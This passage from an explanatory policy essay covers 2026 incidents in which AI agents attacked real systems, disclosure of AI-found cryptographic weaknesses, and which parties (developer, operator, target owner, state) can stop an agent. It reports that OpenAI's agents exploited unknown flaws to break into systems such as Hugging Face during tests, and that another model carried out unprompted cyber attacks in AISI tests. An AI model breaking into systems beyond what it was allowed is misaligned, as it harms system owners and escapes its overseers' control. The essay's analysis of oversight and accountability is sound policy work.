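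These rules don't clearly cover the 2026 incidents. A product's maker must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws to break into real systems, but a maker could argue that an agent trying to pass a test isn't a malicious actor. Because the duty falls only on the maker, it also wouldn't require OpenAI to report what its agents had done with someone else's software.

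The Act doesn't cover the two volunteers behind the thumbnail library as long as they don't run it as a business. It does cover the company that sells the hospital its records system, which would have to report attacks on its product even if the flaw was in the volunteers' code.

Dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in 2023, before the Act became law. They warned that governments would build up a list of unfixed flaws, which intelligence agencies might use and attackers might steal.

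### Deciding what others may know

Whoever decides when to publish a flaw also decides who can act on it first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their tests of unreleased models had separately exposed weak points in cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, correcting a few lines of code won't help, and organisations will have to switch to different methods.

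The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

There is a good case for withholding the details. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. Until then, a published method would help attackers more than defenders. A rival could work out where to look from even the name of an algorithm. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts delays in disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and respond. She won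 the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, though she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

But outsiders can't check unpublished findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly whether the findings weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the affected standards completely. People speculated, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. On the same day, the NSA called for upgrades to speed up immediately and joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements may be correct, but a hospital deciding whether to replace its encryption this year or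 next can't tell from them how urgent the work is.

The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is a real check, but the public must still rely on governments.

Anthropic handled another finding differently. In November it privately showed several cryptographers a theoretical attack on two of the newer standards, and it published the work on 30 November. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found no practical break. According to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026), the panel concluded that the attack would need more computation than known attacks. This finding was safer to publish because it threatened nothing in use. Still, a similar panel could examine the secret findings and publish only its judgement of how serious they are.

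Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is reportedly considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users can do and first access to significant findings, but Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

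OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said that foreign companies would do the work instead, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. One unnamed source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this work.

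The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, used an exploit that Microsoft said was stolen from the NSA. The agency had kept the underlying flaw secret for years. If it saw AI companies' findings first, it would have to decide whether to disclose or keep secret more flaws like this, and outsiders wouldn't know how it decided.

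### Who should be able to stop an agent?

Four parties could say no to an agent, and each can stop something different.

| Who | What they can stop | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every copy of the model it hosts | OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert |
| Operator | Its own runs | AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert |
| Owner of the target | Access to its own systems | Hugging Face cut the agents off; a maintainer refused malicious code |
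| State | Models from companies it can regulate | The Commerce Department took two models offline |

OpenAI was both developer and operator, so the same company chose the test, received the warnings and had an interest in finishing the test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that whoever removes known safety measures "owns what happens next". By that rule, AISI would be responsible for what Mythos 5 did in its tests. But Anthropic had trained the model, and five other models caused no trouble in the same tests. It makes sense to hold the operator responsible for the set-up and the developer responsible for the training, since those are the parts they control.

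Operators are usually best placed to stop a run quickly, because they know what the agent was supposed to do. AISI also disabled access to the models for all its users later that day and briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI is a government body, so even state-run tests need someone outside the test who can object.

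The owner of a targeted system has the strongest claim to refuse, since it never agreed to take part. The owner doesn't need to know whose agent it is or why it is there. But the owner can act only after noticing the agent, and only on its own systems. Hugging Face could cut the agents off, but it couldn't stop them at their source. Mishcon de Reya warns that defenders who reach beyond their own systems may break the same computer-misuse laws as attackers.

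A government can overrule a company that won't stop, but it is badly placed to act first because it usually learns of an incident from the people involved. During the attack on Hugging Face, even OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible, so nobody could have told the government which model to shut down. A national shutdown also takes the model away from defenders, which is a good reason to prefer the graduated powers in Lieu's bill to another export-control order, and to require the government to publish its reasons afterwards.

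Each of these parties may stop an agent within its own area without the others' agreement. But a second party should review any restart, because the company that ran the test may not understand what went wrong. Before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, for example, an outside evaluator could have asked what had changed.

When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, the developer cannot shut it off, and the operator may be the attacker. A state can act only if it can find the operator and has jurisdiction, so in practice the target's owner is often the one who has to block the agent.
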